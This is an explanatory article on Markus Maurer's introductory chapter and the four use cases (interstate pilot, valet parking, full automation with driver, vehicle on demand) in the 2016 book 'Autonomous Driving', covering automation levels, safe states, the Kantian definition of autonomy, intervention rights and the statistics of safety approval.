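# Markus Maurer's chapters in "Autonomous Driving" (2016): the introduction and the four use cases

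## The book and Maurer's definition of autonomous driving

*Autonomous Driving: Technical, Legal and Social Aspects* is a collection of 32 chapters on self-driving cars, written mostly by specialists from Germany and the United States. Markus Maurer, Chris Gerdes, Barbara Lenz and Hermann Winner edited the book. Springer published it in German in 2015 and in English in 2016, and the electronic edition is free. In the opening chapter, Maurer explains what the contributors meant by "autonomous driving". In the second, eight authors describe four imagined vehicles, the "use cases", which gave the other contributors common examples to reason about.

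Maurer is an electrical engineer who studied and earned his doctorate in Munich. He then developed driver-assistance systems at Audi before becoming professor of electronic vehicle systems at the Technical University of Braunschweig. His fellow editors are Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford; Winner, an automotive engineer in Darmstadt; and Lenz, a geographer who heads the transport research institute of the German Aerospace Centre.

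### The project behind the book

The book came out of a research project called "Autonomous Driving – Villa Ladenburg", which ran from October 2012 to September 2014. The Daimler and Benz Foundation funded the project and put its support at 1.5 million euros (Daimler and Benz Foundation, 2015). The foundation, which the car maker Daimler-Benz set up in 1986 in memory of its two founders, is based in the Benz family's former house in Ladenburg, a town in Baden.

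The project had close ties to the car industry. The Daimler and Benz Foundation invited journalists to meet Maurer, the spokesman of the project's core team, together with Thomas Weber, who chaired the foundation's board of trustees. Weber also sat on Daimler's management board, where he was responsible for research and for developing Mercedes cars. Maurer writes in his introduction that scientific questions guided the researchers, independently of commercial interests. The invitation raised some topics that were awkward for a manufacturer, including who is responsible for accidents and whether the public would accept the cars.

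The four editors were the core team, and Eva Fraedrich, Walther Wachenfeld and Thomas Winkle did research for them. In the first year the team collected more than 200 questions about autonomous driving and turned them into specification sheets of what the book's authors were to address. The team presented its definitions and the four use cases at a workshop in Stuttgart in November 2013. The authors presented and debated their answers at two further workshops, in Monterey in February 2014 and in Walting in March. The definition therefore came before the research. The team chose it so that lawyers, geographers and engineers would be talking about the same thing, and Maurer calls the choice "highly subjective".

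Maurer alone wrote the introduction, which contains the argument from Kant described below. The second chapter, which presents the use cases, is by Wachenfeld (first author), Winner, Gerdes, Lenz, Maurer, Sven Beiker, Fraedrich and Winkle.

Maurer lists only what he considers the most common reasons for wanting autonomous cars, beginning with road deaths. The World Health Organization counted 1.24 million worldwide in 2010, although the German figure was falling almost every year. The worldwide total shows how much room there is for improvement, but it isn't evidence that automated cars would bring that improvement. Maurer leaves that problem to a later chapter, where Winkle asks under what conditions anyone can forecast a safety benefit before the cars reach the market.

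Maurer next considers how automation could help drivers. Some are bored in stop-and-go traffic or on long motorway drives. Others are temporarily unfit to drive because of medication, tiredness or inattention. Still others are unfit because of age, illness or weak muscles, and a self-driving car would make it possible for them to get about. Maurer also expects full automation to offer the greatest potential for smoother traffic, an aim that goes back to Prometheus, a European research programme that ran from 1987 to 1994 and whose full title included the words "highest efficiency and unprecedented safety". He mentions freight separately, and adds that hardly anyone had yet studied how much autonomous cars might change transport systems and cities.

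### Full automation and the safe state

Maurer's definition has a technical part and a philosophical part. The technical part comes from the BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, where a working group had drawn up a scale of automation so that engineers and lawyers could agree on terms. Outside Germany, the usual scale is now the levels from 0 to 5 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued those levels in January 2014, while the Villa Ladenburg project was still running. The two scales match closely at the lower levels but less well at the higher ones.

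| BASt level | Division of labour | Nearest SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, driver only | The driver steers, accelerates and brakes throughout | 0, no driving automation |
| 1, assisted | The system handles either steering or speed; the driver does the rest and watches | 1, driver assistance |
| 2, partially automated | The system handles both for a time; the driver watches constantly | 2, partial driving automation |
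| 3, highly automated | The driver need not watch constantly, but must take over on request | 3, conditional driving automation |
| 4, fully automated | The driver need not watch; if nobody takes over, the system reaches a state of minimal risk by itself | 4, high driving automation |
| No equivalent | The system drives wherever and whenever a human could | 5, full driving automation |

The BASt and SAE names are easy to confuse. "Fully automated" in the BASt sense corresponds to SAE's level 4, "high" automation, not its level 5, "full" automation. A fully automated system in the BASt sense has to manage without a human only within the limits of its specification, which might cover nothing but motorways. The second chapter uses another term, "fully autonomous vehicle", for a car that can drive almost every route a human-driven car can. According to the chapter, this term describes the vehicle,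 whereas the BASt levels describe a degree of automation.

Maurer considers the absence of a supervising driver the hardest part of the highest level of automation. In a car with less automation, a person knows roughly what the system can do, notices when something has gone wrong and brings the car to safety. A fully automated car must do all of this itself. It has to monitor its own condition and detect faults or a drop in performance. If performance threatens to fall, the car must start and complete the change to a safe state before it does. The car therefore needs a safe state to change to, and Maurer asks what that could be at 65 miles per hour, or at the higher speeds German motorways allow.

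Stopping is a poor general answer to his question. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 29 metres every second, and its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in a little over 50 metres and about three and a half seconds. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs some 210 metres and more than 14 seconds. Something must steer for all of that time, even if the car is stopping because of a fault in its steering or sensors. Once stopped, it may be standing in a lane where other cars are arriving at 65 miles per hour. Maurer gives no general answer in the introduction, but in the second chapter he and his co-authors send their motorway car to the emergency lane or just past the next exit.

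Researchers at Maurer's institute have since become more wary of the word "safe". In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), including Maurer, observe that some risk always remains in a state of minimal risk. They object to a German regulation under which a vehicle must leave the road immediately if its risk-minimal state endangers traffic, because taken literally, this would require the minimum risk to be zero. Kröger and Brettin (2026) go further in *Automated vehicles*, writing that the minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available in the circumstances and need not be acceptable.

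They also ask what happens afterwards, which the 2016 definition does not cover. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly thirty reasons why a car might have to stop, from flash ice and software errors to violent interference by passengers. Somebody, probably a remote operator, must then find out whether the cause has gone and decide whether the car should stay on the hard shoulder, rejoin the traffic or move to a better place. European rules let the car leave its minimal risk condition only after a check confirms that the cause has disappeared. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for a car whose fault persists, so a vehicle could meet the BASt definition and still leave its passengers stranded beside a motorway.

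Maurer's strict definition let him take a sober view of the demonstrations then in the news. He cites the engineer Sebastian Ohl, who had pointed out that the prototypes research institutes, car makers and IT companies had shown on public roads were only partially automated in BASt terms, because safety drivers were supervising them. Some trips had gone well without the driver intervening, but Maurer did not count these as proof. On such a trip, the human is still there to notice and handle a failure, so the car never has to show that it can do so alone. Maurer wrote that no production-ready safety concept existed and that evidence was still lacking that fully automated journeys on public roads were feasible. He was writing in the mid-2010s, before companies such as Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver, but his standard of proof still applies.

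### Kant, Feil and the carriage horse

Maurer turned to Kant's concept of autonomy to address how an automated car ought to behave, which BASt's scale does not cover. The German theologian Ernst Feil had described this concept as "self-determination within a superordinate (moral) law". Maurer says that people lay down the moral law for a car when they program its behaviour. The car must then continually decide how to act in traffic within the rules and constraints of its program.

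Maurer introduces autonomy by comparing the car with the horse-drawn carriage. The word "automobile" joins the Greek for "self" to the Latin for "mobile", and the car's inventors were glad to be mobile without horses. But giving up horses also meant losing a form of autonomy. The word "autonomy" combines "self" with *nomos*, Greek for a law that people make, and a trained carriage horse kept within simple laws and avoided obstacles. If the driver was no longer quite fit for the journey, the horse could often bring the carriage home, or would at least end up grazing by the roadside, which Maurer counts as a safe state. On this account, the autonomous car regains an ability lost with the horse and is meant to go well beyond it.

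The argument from the horse is charming and useful, because a horse and a programmed car both apply rules that somebody else made, without anyone steering. But nobody would call the horse autonomous in Kant's sense, and the same problem applies to the car. Kant called a will autonomous when it gives itself the law it obeys, and heteronomous when it takes its law from outside. A car that follows rules from a software department would be a clear case of heteronomy, if it had a will at all.

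Feil's wording is looser than that. It places self-determination inside a higher law and leaves open who wrote the law. *Autonomie*, a German handbook article by the Bayreuth philosopher Niels Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), supplies an old precedent. The term began in politics, where Greek city-states used it to claim self-determination against tyrants at home and foreign rulers abroad. That self-determination always had limits, among them the rules of the alliances to which the cities belonged. Maurer's car resembles such a city more than it resembles Kant's moral person, because other people set the limits within which it selects a speed, a lane or a gap to pull into.

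Gottschalk-Mazouz does not mention Maurer in his text or bibliography, but he would deny that the vehicle determines *itself*. Personal, moral and political autonomy all presuppose a "self" that can demand respect and consideration from others. Technical systems cannot have these forms of autonomy as long as people do not recognise them as persons or as moral or political subjects. When engineers call a system autonomous, they usually mean that it works independently, without outside power, guidance or a user stepping in. Gottschalk-Mazouz suggests reading every such claim as "x is autonomous in respect a under conditions b", which would suit the BASt levels well.

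He also breaks human autonomy down into three abilities: to find out something about oneself, to evaluate it, and to change it if need be. A fully automated car comes surprisingly close to this, since it monitors its own condition, compares the result with a limit and changes its behaviour. It falls short on evaluation, which for Gottschalk-Mazouz means being convinced that what one does is right or worthwhile, and taking a stance for which others can praise or blame one. The car only compares a reading with a threshold that an engineer chose, and nobody blames the car if that threshold is wrong.

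Engineers also object to the word "autonomous", and SAE International advises against using it. Part of the reason is that autonomy in legal usage means the capacity for self-governance, while even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Nicols of SAE told Mobility Engineering that people who hear the word could think these systems have their own decision-making process. The objection is to a popular word rather than to Maurer, who would accept the facts behind it, since he states in his definition that people program the rules.

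Maurer reports that experts from various disciplines reacted to the definition with anything from complete rejection to carefully considered approval. He does not argue with those who rejected it. He defends the definition as useful, whatever one thinks of it as philosophy, because it lets him point to the direct link between developing a technology and asking ethical questions. Over ten years of teaching in Braunschweig and Munich, he saw engineering students realise, when they encountered the definition, that they would have to implement "moral laws" with the utmost consistency as well as research and develop technology. His example is the dilemma in which an accident will injure at least one road user whatever the car does. Gerdes and the philosopher Patrick Lin take up this subject in later chapters.

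This is weak evidence, since it is one teacher's impression of his own students with no comparison group, but the claim is plausible. An engineer who has to say which law the car follows can hardly keep believing that braking distances are purely technical. But the lesson comes from the sentence about programmers and doesn't depend on Kant. Gottschalk-Mazouz starts from the machine and reaches much the same conclusion. He argues that because it has no self to hold responsible, the people around it must negotiate who is legally and morally responsible for what, and define this as clearly as they can. The word "autonomous" makes that a little harder to see, because it shifts attention from the people who wrote the rules to the machine that carries them out.

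### From moral law to values

The philosophical half of the definition is already weaker in the second chapter, which quotes Feil at the start but formally defines autonomous driving as full automation plus the assumption that the machine's behaviour stays within "an initially set behavioral framework". This definition mentions neither morality nor the self. A trace of the older idea remains in the term "driving robot", which refers to the hardware and software that take the driver's place "as subject". The authors admit that their definition of this term is incomplete and invite better suggestions.

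Maurer kept working on the ethics of automated driving but changed his approach. According to the Daimler and Benz Foundation's *Value-based decision-making*, he has led a further project funded by the foundation since 2016, in which the engineers study ordinary driving instead of dilemmas. They settled on four values that matter in automated driving: safety, mobility, comfort and compliance with traffic law. In one of their test scenes, parked cars hide the pavement, a ball rolls into the street, and an oncoming vehicle leaves little room to swerve. A human driver slows down, knowing that a child may follow the ball. An automated car without such knowledge would need a fixed rule for this situation, and nobody can write a rule for every situation on an open road.

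The project's answer is to store knowledge from which the vehicle can derive new rules. If it detects a ball, for example, it can infer that a child may follow and that an accident could result, which would violate the value "safety". The planning software then receives a tighter constraint, such as a lower top speed or a minimum distance from the hidden spot. This is the closest Maurer's research comes to a machine that gives itself a law, but it is still far from doing so in Kant's sense. The car may work out a rule that no programmer wrote, but the rule serves values that the researchers selected. In 2020 the team was still combining the parts, and the pandemic had delayed the demonstration in its test vehicle.

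The group's more recent work does not use the definition from Kant and Feil, though this does not amount to a retraction. The vocabulary has also changed. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), which Maurer co-authored, has "automated" in its title, and Nolte and colleagues write of automated vehicles and SAE levels. Kröger and Brettin assemble their definition of an automated driving system from current regulations. The system must be able to obey traffic rules, handle the driving task and recognise its own limits and faults. These requirements roughly match the BASt half of Maurer's definition and leave out the other half.

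Nolte and colleagues replace it with a wider idea of harm. Engineers commonly define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and by harm they mean injury or damage. The Braunschweig group also counts it as harm when a vehicle violates something that the people affected value, such as their mobility or the law. Ethical issues then become part of the same risk calculation as brake failures. An overcautious car may protect people from injury but still do harm by failing to get them where they are going, so developers have to strike a balance and record their reasons. The values in this scheme belong to passengers, pedestrians and the public, so no one has to decide whether the car has a self. In 2016 the law set the bounds of everything the vehicle did, but legality is now one value in a list, and engineers may have to weigh it against the others.

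## The four use cases and how they are described

Maurer's definition covers vehicles as different as a private car that parks itself and a taxi without a steering wheel. Wachenfeld, Winner and colleagues (2015) therefore chose four vehicles to represent typical uses in *Use-Cases des autonomen Fahrens*, the German original of the book's second chapter. They selected these four largely for the different ways they divide the driving between a person and the driving robot. Together, the four vehicles cover a wide range of technical characteristics.

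They did not mean to rule out other vehicles, and they asked contributors to examine the definitions critically from the standpoint of their own fields. Who owns the car, for example, matters less to an engineer than to someone studying the market. In the English edition, they add that they hoped for well-founded changes to the definitions, and for controversy where one discipline depends on a detail that another can ignore.

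### Four assumptions

All four vehicles drive in mixed traffic, among cars at every BASt level from "driver only" upwards. In the German edition, people will probably still be driving at the same time as robots. In the English edition, human and robot driving are "equally likely" while automation gradually arrives, which sounds like a forecast that each will do half the driving and is probably a translation error. Under either wording, the vehicles cannot count on roads free of human drivers or on every nearby car being able to exchange data with them.

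The authors accept that hardware will still break and software will still contain errors. They assume that an autonomous vehicle built to the state of the art is at least as reliable and safe in this respect as a conventional car. They give ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, as an example of the state of the art. This assumption is demanding because nobody in a vehicle on demand can steer to the side of the road after an electronic failure, so the vehicle needs fewer faults or backup systems to be as safe as a conventional car.

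The most convenient assumption is that the driving robot performs about as well, and succeeds about as often, as a person. The authors use it instead of specifying weather, light and road surfaces. In heavy rain, for example, the robot ends the journey only when a human driver would also stop. The same assumption covers snow on the lane markings and a traffic sign hidden by a bush. This let lawyers and planners start work without waiting for engineers to solve these problems, but it also left much of the hardest engineering out of the descriptions.

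The authors explicitly leave open whether users and society would be content with human quality, and how anyone could measure and prove it. The word "human" is also ambiguous. The average across all drivers includes the drunk, the tired and the distracted, so a robot could match it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. In a report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission distinguished between being "safer than the average human driver" and being as safe as a competent and careful driver, treating them as separate options. Contributors with different standards in mind could easily reach different conclusions about liability or public acceptance.

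Finally, the vehicles obey the traffic rules of the country or American state they are driving in. The authors recognize that this creates a dilemma over whether the robot may, or even can, break a rule to prevent greater harm. Crossing a solid line to avoid a child would be a mild case. They assume that legally valid rules, or "meta-rules" about when to apply them, cover such situations, and that the state has approved autonomous driving. They leave open what the rules are and how to obtain approval.

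European law has since filled part of the gap. According to a summary by the French government's directorate for transport infrastructure and mobility (DGITM, 2022), an automated system must take the vulnerability of road users into account when it tries to avoid a collision, but must not favour some lives over others. This rules out, for example, a car that ranks people by age. Engineers still have to work out how a car can take special care of a pedestrian without favouring the pedestrian's life over its passenger's.

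### Three levels and nine characteristics

The description of driving is based on the work of the engineer Edmund Donges, who divided the task into three levels. *Navigation* means choosing a route, estimating how long it will take and changing it if there is an accident or a traffic jam. *Guidance* means choosing a path and a speed based on the traffic ahead, and acting early enough to keep later corrections small. *Stabilisation* means making those corrections. On a trip to the station, choosing the ring road is navigation, slowing down for a bus that is pulling out is guidance, and moving the wheel slightly against a gust of wind is stabilisation.

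The authors replace stabilisation with the broader term *control*, because a vehicle may have to leave stable driving on purpose to complete its task. The European Union's rules for automated vehicles now make a similar distinction between "tactical" functions, such as overtaking and choosing a speed, and "operational" ones, such as tiny changes in steering and braking.

The authors derived nine characteristics, lettered A to I, from Donges's model. Characteristic A is what the vehicle carries: nothing, cargo, people who have agreed on their destinations (private transport), or people who have not (public transport). Bus passengers have not agreed on a destination, but they reach their own because the bus follows a timetable. B is the maximum gross weight, in classes of around 500 kilograms and 2, 8 and 32 tonnes. C is the top speed, in classes of up to 5, 30, 60, 120 and 240 km/h.

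Characteristic D, the scenery, is the kind of place where the vehicle drives itself. The chapter lists nine kinds, from open terrain and farm tracks to motorways and closed industrial sites. It also distinguishes between letting the vehicle drive itself on every road of a given kind and only on approved ones. Approval might involve special maintenance or an enriched map, and might apply only at certain times. The chapter leaves open whether a public or a private body would grant it.

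Characteristic E describes what else is moving around the vehicle. Since the authors assume mixed traffic, they use only two of their four values, traffic of every kind and motor vehicles alone. They assign the motorway to the second because they consider a pedestrian straying onto it too improbable to affect the classification. That is reasonable for sorting use cases, but a manufacturer could hardly ignore such pedestrians when designing a car. The authors list police officers as an example only under traffic of every kind, although officers sometimes wave cars past an accident on a motorway.

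Characteristic F covers the reasons for which the robot exchanges information with others, leaving out entertainment. There are eight:

- to improve navigation, with a traffic centre that covers several hundred kilometres
- to improve guidance, with nearby vehicles and a local traffic centre, for example so that cars can drive in a convoy
- to improve control, so that neighbouring vehicles avoid colliding
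- to share what the robot has perceived of its surroundings, for example to improve a map
- to receive updates that make the robot drive better
- to monitor the robot, including recording evidence in case of an accident
- to monitor the occupants, possibly by video, sound and heartbeat
- to let an occupant call for help

The last two differ in consent. An occupant who makes an emergency call decides whether to share information, whereas monitoring passes it on without the occupant doing anything.

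Characteristics G and H both deal with a robot that cannot drive any further, but for different reasons. An *operating limit* is a foreseeable boundary, such as the motorway exit where the interstate pilot has to hand over. A *functional limit* is a condition inside the permitted area that nobody could have predicted in detail. The authors' example is a branch that the vehicle cannot pass without touching. Many human drivers would push through the leaves, but the robot, although it recognises the problem early, is not allowed to decide to drive into an object.

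The *availability concept* (G) determines how the journey continues after a functional limit. The vehicle may wait until the obstacle has gone, or it may get help from a driver on board, a remote operator, a specially trained pilot or a tow truck that connects to the vehicle and operates its hardware directly. The authors deliberately leave open whether the helper takes over the driving or only makes the decision, such as whether the vehicle may touch the branch. The *extension concept* (H) determines whether and how the vehicle travels beyond its operating limit. A driver, a remote operator or a pilot may take over, or another means of transport, such as a car train, may carry it. Characteristic I, the options for intervention, specifies who may intervene in the robot's driving.

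### The four vehicles

The interstate pilot drives only on motorways and similar expressways. The driver can switch it on after joining the motorway, preferably entering a destination at the same time. The robot then handles navigation, guidance and control until the car reaches the exit or the end of the motorway, or the driver deliberately takes over. Meanwhile, the driver is a passenger and need not follow the traffic. At the exit, the robot checks that the driver is ready. If the driver is asleep or unaware of the situation, the robot takes the car to the emergency lane or just beyond the exit. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, later drafted a similar idea, in which autonomous vehicles stop at the safest possible place with their hazard lights on.

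Autonomous valet parking begins after the driver has got out at work, the gym or home. The empty car drives itself to a private, public or company parking space, and returns when an authorised user gives it a pick-up address. Somebody must always assign it a parking area, because the use case excludes cars that circle the streets looking for a space. The car park operator may also have it moved. The car drives on ordinary streets, among pedestrians and cyclists, which is a bigger task than parking inside a closed garage. It has no availability concept, so if a branch blocks its way, it waits.

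Full automation with driver resembles today's use of private cars, and the authors thought it came closest to what most people then imagined autonomous driving to be. The robot can drive on almost all roads in the country where the car is licensed, but only on approved stretches. A new car park or a rerouted road might be off limits for a while, and streets where many pedestrians cross might stay off limits. The driver stays on board and can take over. The authors also imagined a service provider choosing the route for advertising and paying part of the fuel or travel costs in return.

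Occupants of a vehicle on demand cannot drive it. They can only set the destination or order a safe exit, so designers can leave out the driver's seat. The vehicle can carry cargo almost around the clock, as long as it has energy. The authors suggest two possible businesses: a mixture of taxi and car-sharing, and a vehicle that uses a social network to plan routes and bring people together.

The table gives the values from the German edition.

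| Characteristic | Interstate pilot | Autonomous valet parking | Full automation with driver | Vehicle on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, load | People with agreed destinations | Nothing | People with agreed destinations | Nothing, cargo, or people with or without agreed destinations |
| B, gross weight | 500 kg to 8 t | 500 kg to 8 t | 500 kg to 2 t | 500 kg to 8 t |
| C, top speed | 120 km/h | 30 km/h | 240 km/h | 120 km/h |
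| D, scenery | Motorways, without special approval | Car parks, access roads and built-up main roads, without special approval | Farm tracks to motorways, only with approval | Farm tracks to motorways, without special approval |
| E, other traffic | Motor vehicles only | Every kind | Every kind | Every kind |
| F, information | Navigation, guidance, control, surroundings | Navigation, control, monitoring of the robot | As for the interstate pilot, plus updates and monitoring of the robot | As for the interstate pilot, plus monitoring of robot and occupants, and emergency calls |
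| G, help at a functional limit | Driver | None | Driver | Remote operator |
| H, travel beyond the operating limit | Driver | Driver | Driver | None |
| I, who can intervene | User only | Police and ambulance, then service provider, then user | User, ahead of police, ambulance and service provider | Police and ambulance rank highest; service provider outranks user |

In the German table for the vehicle on demand, Wachenfeld and colleagues give all eight information purposes by number but name only seven, leaving out updates to the robot. This is probably an oversight, since a vehicle that no occupant can drive would presumably need updates at least as much as the others.

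Full automation with driver has the highest top speed, but the vehicle on demand is harder for the driving robot in other ways. The robot must handle every road of the listed types, whereas full automation with driver can be limited to approved stretches and can rely on the driver for help. The vehicle on demand needs no extension concept because its operating area already covers every journey its makers specify. It still needs a remote operator for unexpected obstacles, such as a branch on the road.

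None of the four vehicles belongs to the 32-tonne class, which the authors created for heavy trucks. The vehicle on demand can carry goods, but only in vans and light trucks of up to about 8 tonnes. The use cases therefore omit long-distance trucks, for which driving almost around the clock would be an obvious attraction. They also leave out two speed classes, walking pace and up to 60 km/h.

### Why parking and motorways might come first

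The classes of weight and speed follow from the formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the speed. A 2-tonne car has about 69 kilojoules at 30 km/h, 1.1 megajoules at 120 km/h (16 times as much) and 4.4 megajoules at 240 km/h (64 times as much). Each step up in weight class multiplies the energy by four, as does each doubling of the speed. An 8-tonne van at 120 km/h therefore has the same energy as a 2-tonne car at 240 km/h.

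Braking distances differ by the same factors. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the parking car stops in just over 4 metres and about one second. The motorway car needs roughly 70 metres and four seconds to stop from 120 km/h, and a car at 240 km/h needs almost 280 metres and more than eight seconds. These figures exclude the time the robot needs to detect the problem. Because the parking car can stop so quickly, it has to keep control only briefly after a fault, which makes a safe state much easier to reach than on a motorway.

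The authors nevertheless regard both as candidates for an early start. The motorway has no traffic lights and normally no pedestrians, and they think this simplicity could make up for the high speed. In valet parking, the car is slow and empty, but it meets children, cyclists and delivery vans, and even at 30 km/h a 2-tonne car can kill a pedestrian. A slow car may also hold up the traffic behind it, which the authors admit could limit its usefulness.

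They were less certain about this order than English readers might think. In the English edition, the first two use cases "are seen as introductory versions", while in the German edition they are only conceivable as such. The German text also states only that the simple surroundings could make the interstate pilot an introductory scenario. For valet parking, however, the German wording is firm, while the English text states only that the case seems suitable.

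### Who may overrule whom

The authors distinguish between the means to intervene in the driving and the right to do so. A child in the driver's seat has the means but isn't allowed to use them, while a driver sitting in the back may be entitled to intervene but can't reach the controls. A person or organisation counts as able to intervene only if the vehicle offers the necessary interface and the law permits its use at the same level of the driving task. The authors rely on law and adult supervision, not technology, to keep children from driving, as is the case with today's cars.

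If several parties intervene at once, a ranking in the vehicle's design determines whose command the vehicle follows. The levels of the driving task are also ranked. Control always overrides guidance, and guidance always overrides navigation, so a new destination cannot cancel an emergency manoeuvre.

For valet parking, the police and ambulance services rank highest among those who can intervene. They can slow the car, change its route or destination, and order a safe exit, which for an empty car can only mean a quick and safe stop. The service provider ranks next, and the user, who is outside the car, ranks last. This order is easy to defend because nobody is on board who could be trapped by an outside command. In the interstate pilot, only the user can intervene. The police have no electronic access, so the robot has to detect and obey their signals as it would any other traffic rule.

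In full automation with driver, the police can influence the car's path and speed, but the user can overrule them. This is close to the present situation, in which an officer signals, the driver decides whether to stop, and the law punishes a refusal. The user's override also offers some protection against impostors. *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a blog post adapted from a book on the safety of such vehicles, includes the case of an occupant who suspects that the officer stopping the car is a criminal. The occupant might want to keep moving until an emergency dispatcher confirms that the stop is genuine. However, the override also means that the police cannot use their access to stop a driver who is determined to get away.

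The order of priority is reversed in a vehicle on demand. The service provider and the police can overrule the passenger, even on a safe exit, and the passenger then has to stay in the vehicle. Yet the authors introduced the safe exit so that an occupant could *always* get out safely by the quickest means, even one who could neither drive nor change the destination. They add that this works if the occupant's command has the highest priority, but they give it a lower one in the vehicle on demand, the only use case where no occupant can ever drive.

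They defend the ranking by comparing it with a taxi, whose driver can stop as quickly as possible when a passenger asks, but can in principle ignore the request and drive wherever he likes. The driver does have that physical power, but they themselves distinguish between means and rights, and a driver who refuses to let a passenger out without a good reason would usually be breaking the law. The comparison therefore shows that somebody else can control the vehicle, but not that a company should have the right to keep a passenger inside.

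A taxi driver is in the car with the passengers, so he can smell smoke and will want to get out too, and he can hear if one passenger threatens another. A remote operator depends on cameras, microphones and a working connection. *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* lists fire, claustrophobia and fear of a fellow passenger among the reasons for leaving in a hurry. The last is particularly relevant to a vehicle on demand, which may carry strangers with different destinations. The post also warns that remote operators are expensive and that passengers might have to wait for one, especially during a natural disaster, when many vehicles need help at once.

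There are good reasons not to obey every passenger. Someone might stop a vehicle to block traffic, or try to get out on a bridge with no footway. An eight-year-old might want to get out in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school. The definition of the safe exit already deals with some of these cases, because the vehicle must first reach a state in which people can leave it safely, and the middle of a highway would rarely qualify. The cases are harder when the place is safe but the passenger, such as a young child or somebody very drunk, is not fit to be alone there.

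The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has proposed a different division of power for driverless fleets. WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, under the proposal, a passenger who perceives an emergency could order a controlled stop, and the fleet's operators could restart the vehicle afterwards. The vehicle would stop before anyone judged the passenger's reason. If the passenger were the eight-year-old, the operators would then have to decide whether to drive on to school, provided the child was still in the vehicle.

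## What researchers did with the four use cases

A manufacturer would have to show that an interstate pilot is safe before selling it. Wachenfeld and Winner, who both helped write the use cases, also worked out for the book how far a car with this system would have to drive in tests to show that it is safer than human drivers.

### The interstate pilot and the approval trap

Car makers test a new model with test drivers in a limited set of situations. If the test drivers can control the car, the makers assume that anyone with a driving licence can too, even in situations nobody tested. This is reasonable because a licence holder has spent years in traffic and knows roughly how other people behave. Wachenfeld and Winner knew of no valid way to test a self-driving car for such abilities, so they asked what it would take to judge it by its accident record alone.

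German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents in 2012, when people drove 709 billion kilometres, or one for every 210 million kilometres. On motorways the average distance between fatal accidents was 662 million kilometres, which the interstate pilot has to exceed.

Wachenfeld and Winner treat fatal accidents as rare, independent random events, so the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution. The expected number of accidents, λ, is the test distance divided by the average distance between accidents. The probability of exactly *k* accidents is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!.

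A short test can make the safer car look worse. Suppose an automated car is twice as safe as a human-driven one, and each covers twice the distance that human drivers average between fatal accidents. The automated car has a 37% chance of exactly one fatal accident, and the human-driven car has a 14% chance of none.

To guard against luck, Wachenfeld and Winner require that a car no better than human drivers have less than a 5% chance of passing. If the test allows no fatal accidents, e^(−λ) must fall to 0.05, which makes λ about 3. The interstate pilot would therefore have to drive three times 662 million kilometres, or about 2 billion, without a fatal accident. Even a car 4.3 times as safe as human drivers would have only a 50% chance of passing. A longer test can allow some accidents, which gives a moderately safer car a better chance. The table applies the formula to the motorway figure.

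| Fatal accidents allowed | Test distance, as a multiple of the human average | Motorway kilometres | How many times safer the car must be for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 billion | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.1 billion | 2.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.2 billion | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.1 billion | 2.1 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 6.1 billion | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 7.0 billion | 1.9 |

Wachenfeld and Winner round the last distance down to ten times the human average, which is 6.62 billion kilometres. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have about five fatal accidents over that distance.

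The interstate pilot would need more than 180 times the 36 million test kilometres that Mercedes drove before releasing the E-Class of 2009. A thousand cars travelling day and night at 100 km/h would take seven and a half years, and strictly speaking they would have to start again after any change to the system. Maurer did not count test drives with safety drivers as proof, and other road users may also behave differently when they see a person at the wheel. Wachenfeld and Winner describe an "approval trap", in which only a large fleet in everyday use could supply the evidence, but the manufacturer needs that evidence before it can sell the cars.

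The exact number depends on their choices. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a test that counted them would be shorter. But automation may reduce minor and serious accidents by different amounts, so a good record on injuries would not prove a good record on deaths. They also don't insist that a new vehicle must be safer than human drivers, and they point out that motorcyclists accept a considerable extra risk because they enjoy riding. The order of magnitude is more robust than the exact number. In his doctoral dissertation, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), Wachenfeld repeated the calculation for all German roads with figures from 2013 and again got more than 2 billion kilometres. He adds that Kalra and Paddock reached a similar result in the United States.

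The calculation also weakens the argument that simple surroundings make motorways a good place to start. People drive well there too, which raises the standard the car has to meet. Statistically, it would be better to start where human drivers often crash.

Wachenfeld and Winner recommend introducing automation in small steps, so that each new system can reuse functions that have already passed testing. They also want to focus testing on critical situations and move some of it to test tracks and simulations. But someone must first check the simulation against real driving, and Wachenfeld later doubted that this would save any effort for the first generation of cars.

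### Limiting the distance instead

Wachenfeld's dissertation starts from the conclusion that the first automated cars will reach the market without statistical proof that they are safe, and usually without proof that they are less safe either. He therefore replaces the demand for a safer car with two smaller ones. Users should receive an honest estimate of the lowest level of safety they might be exposed to, and society should set a maximum number of accidents it will tolerate from automated driving.

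The second demand leads to a cap on the total distance all the cars may drive in a year. The developer makes a pessimistic estimate of the car's safety from the test kilometres and accidents so far, then uses it to calculate how far the cars can drive while being unlikely to exceed the tolerated number of accidents. As the cars cover more kilometres, the developer repeats the calculation, raising the cap if their record is good and lowering it if it is bad, until there is enough data to show whether they are safer than human drivers.

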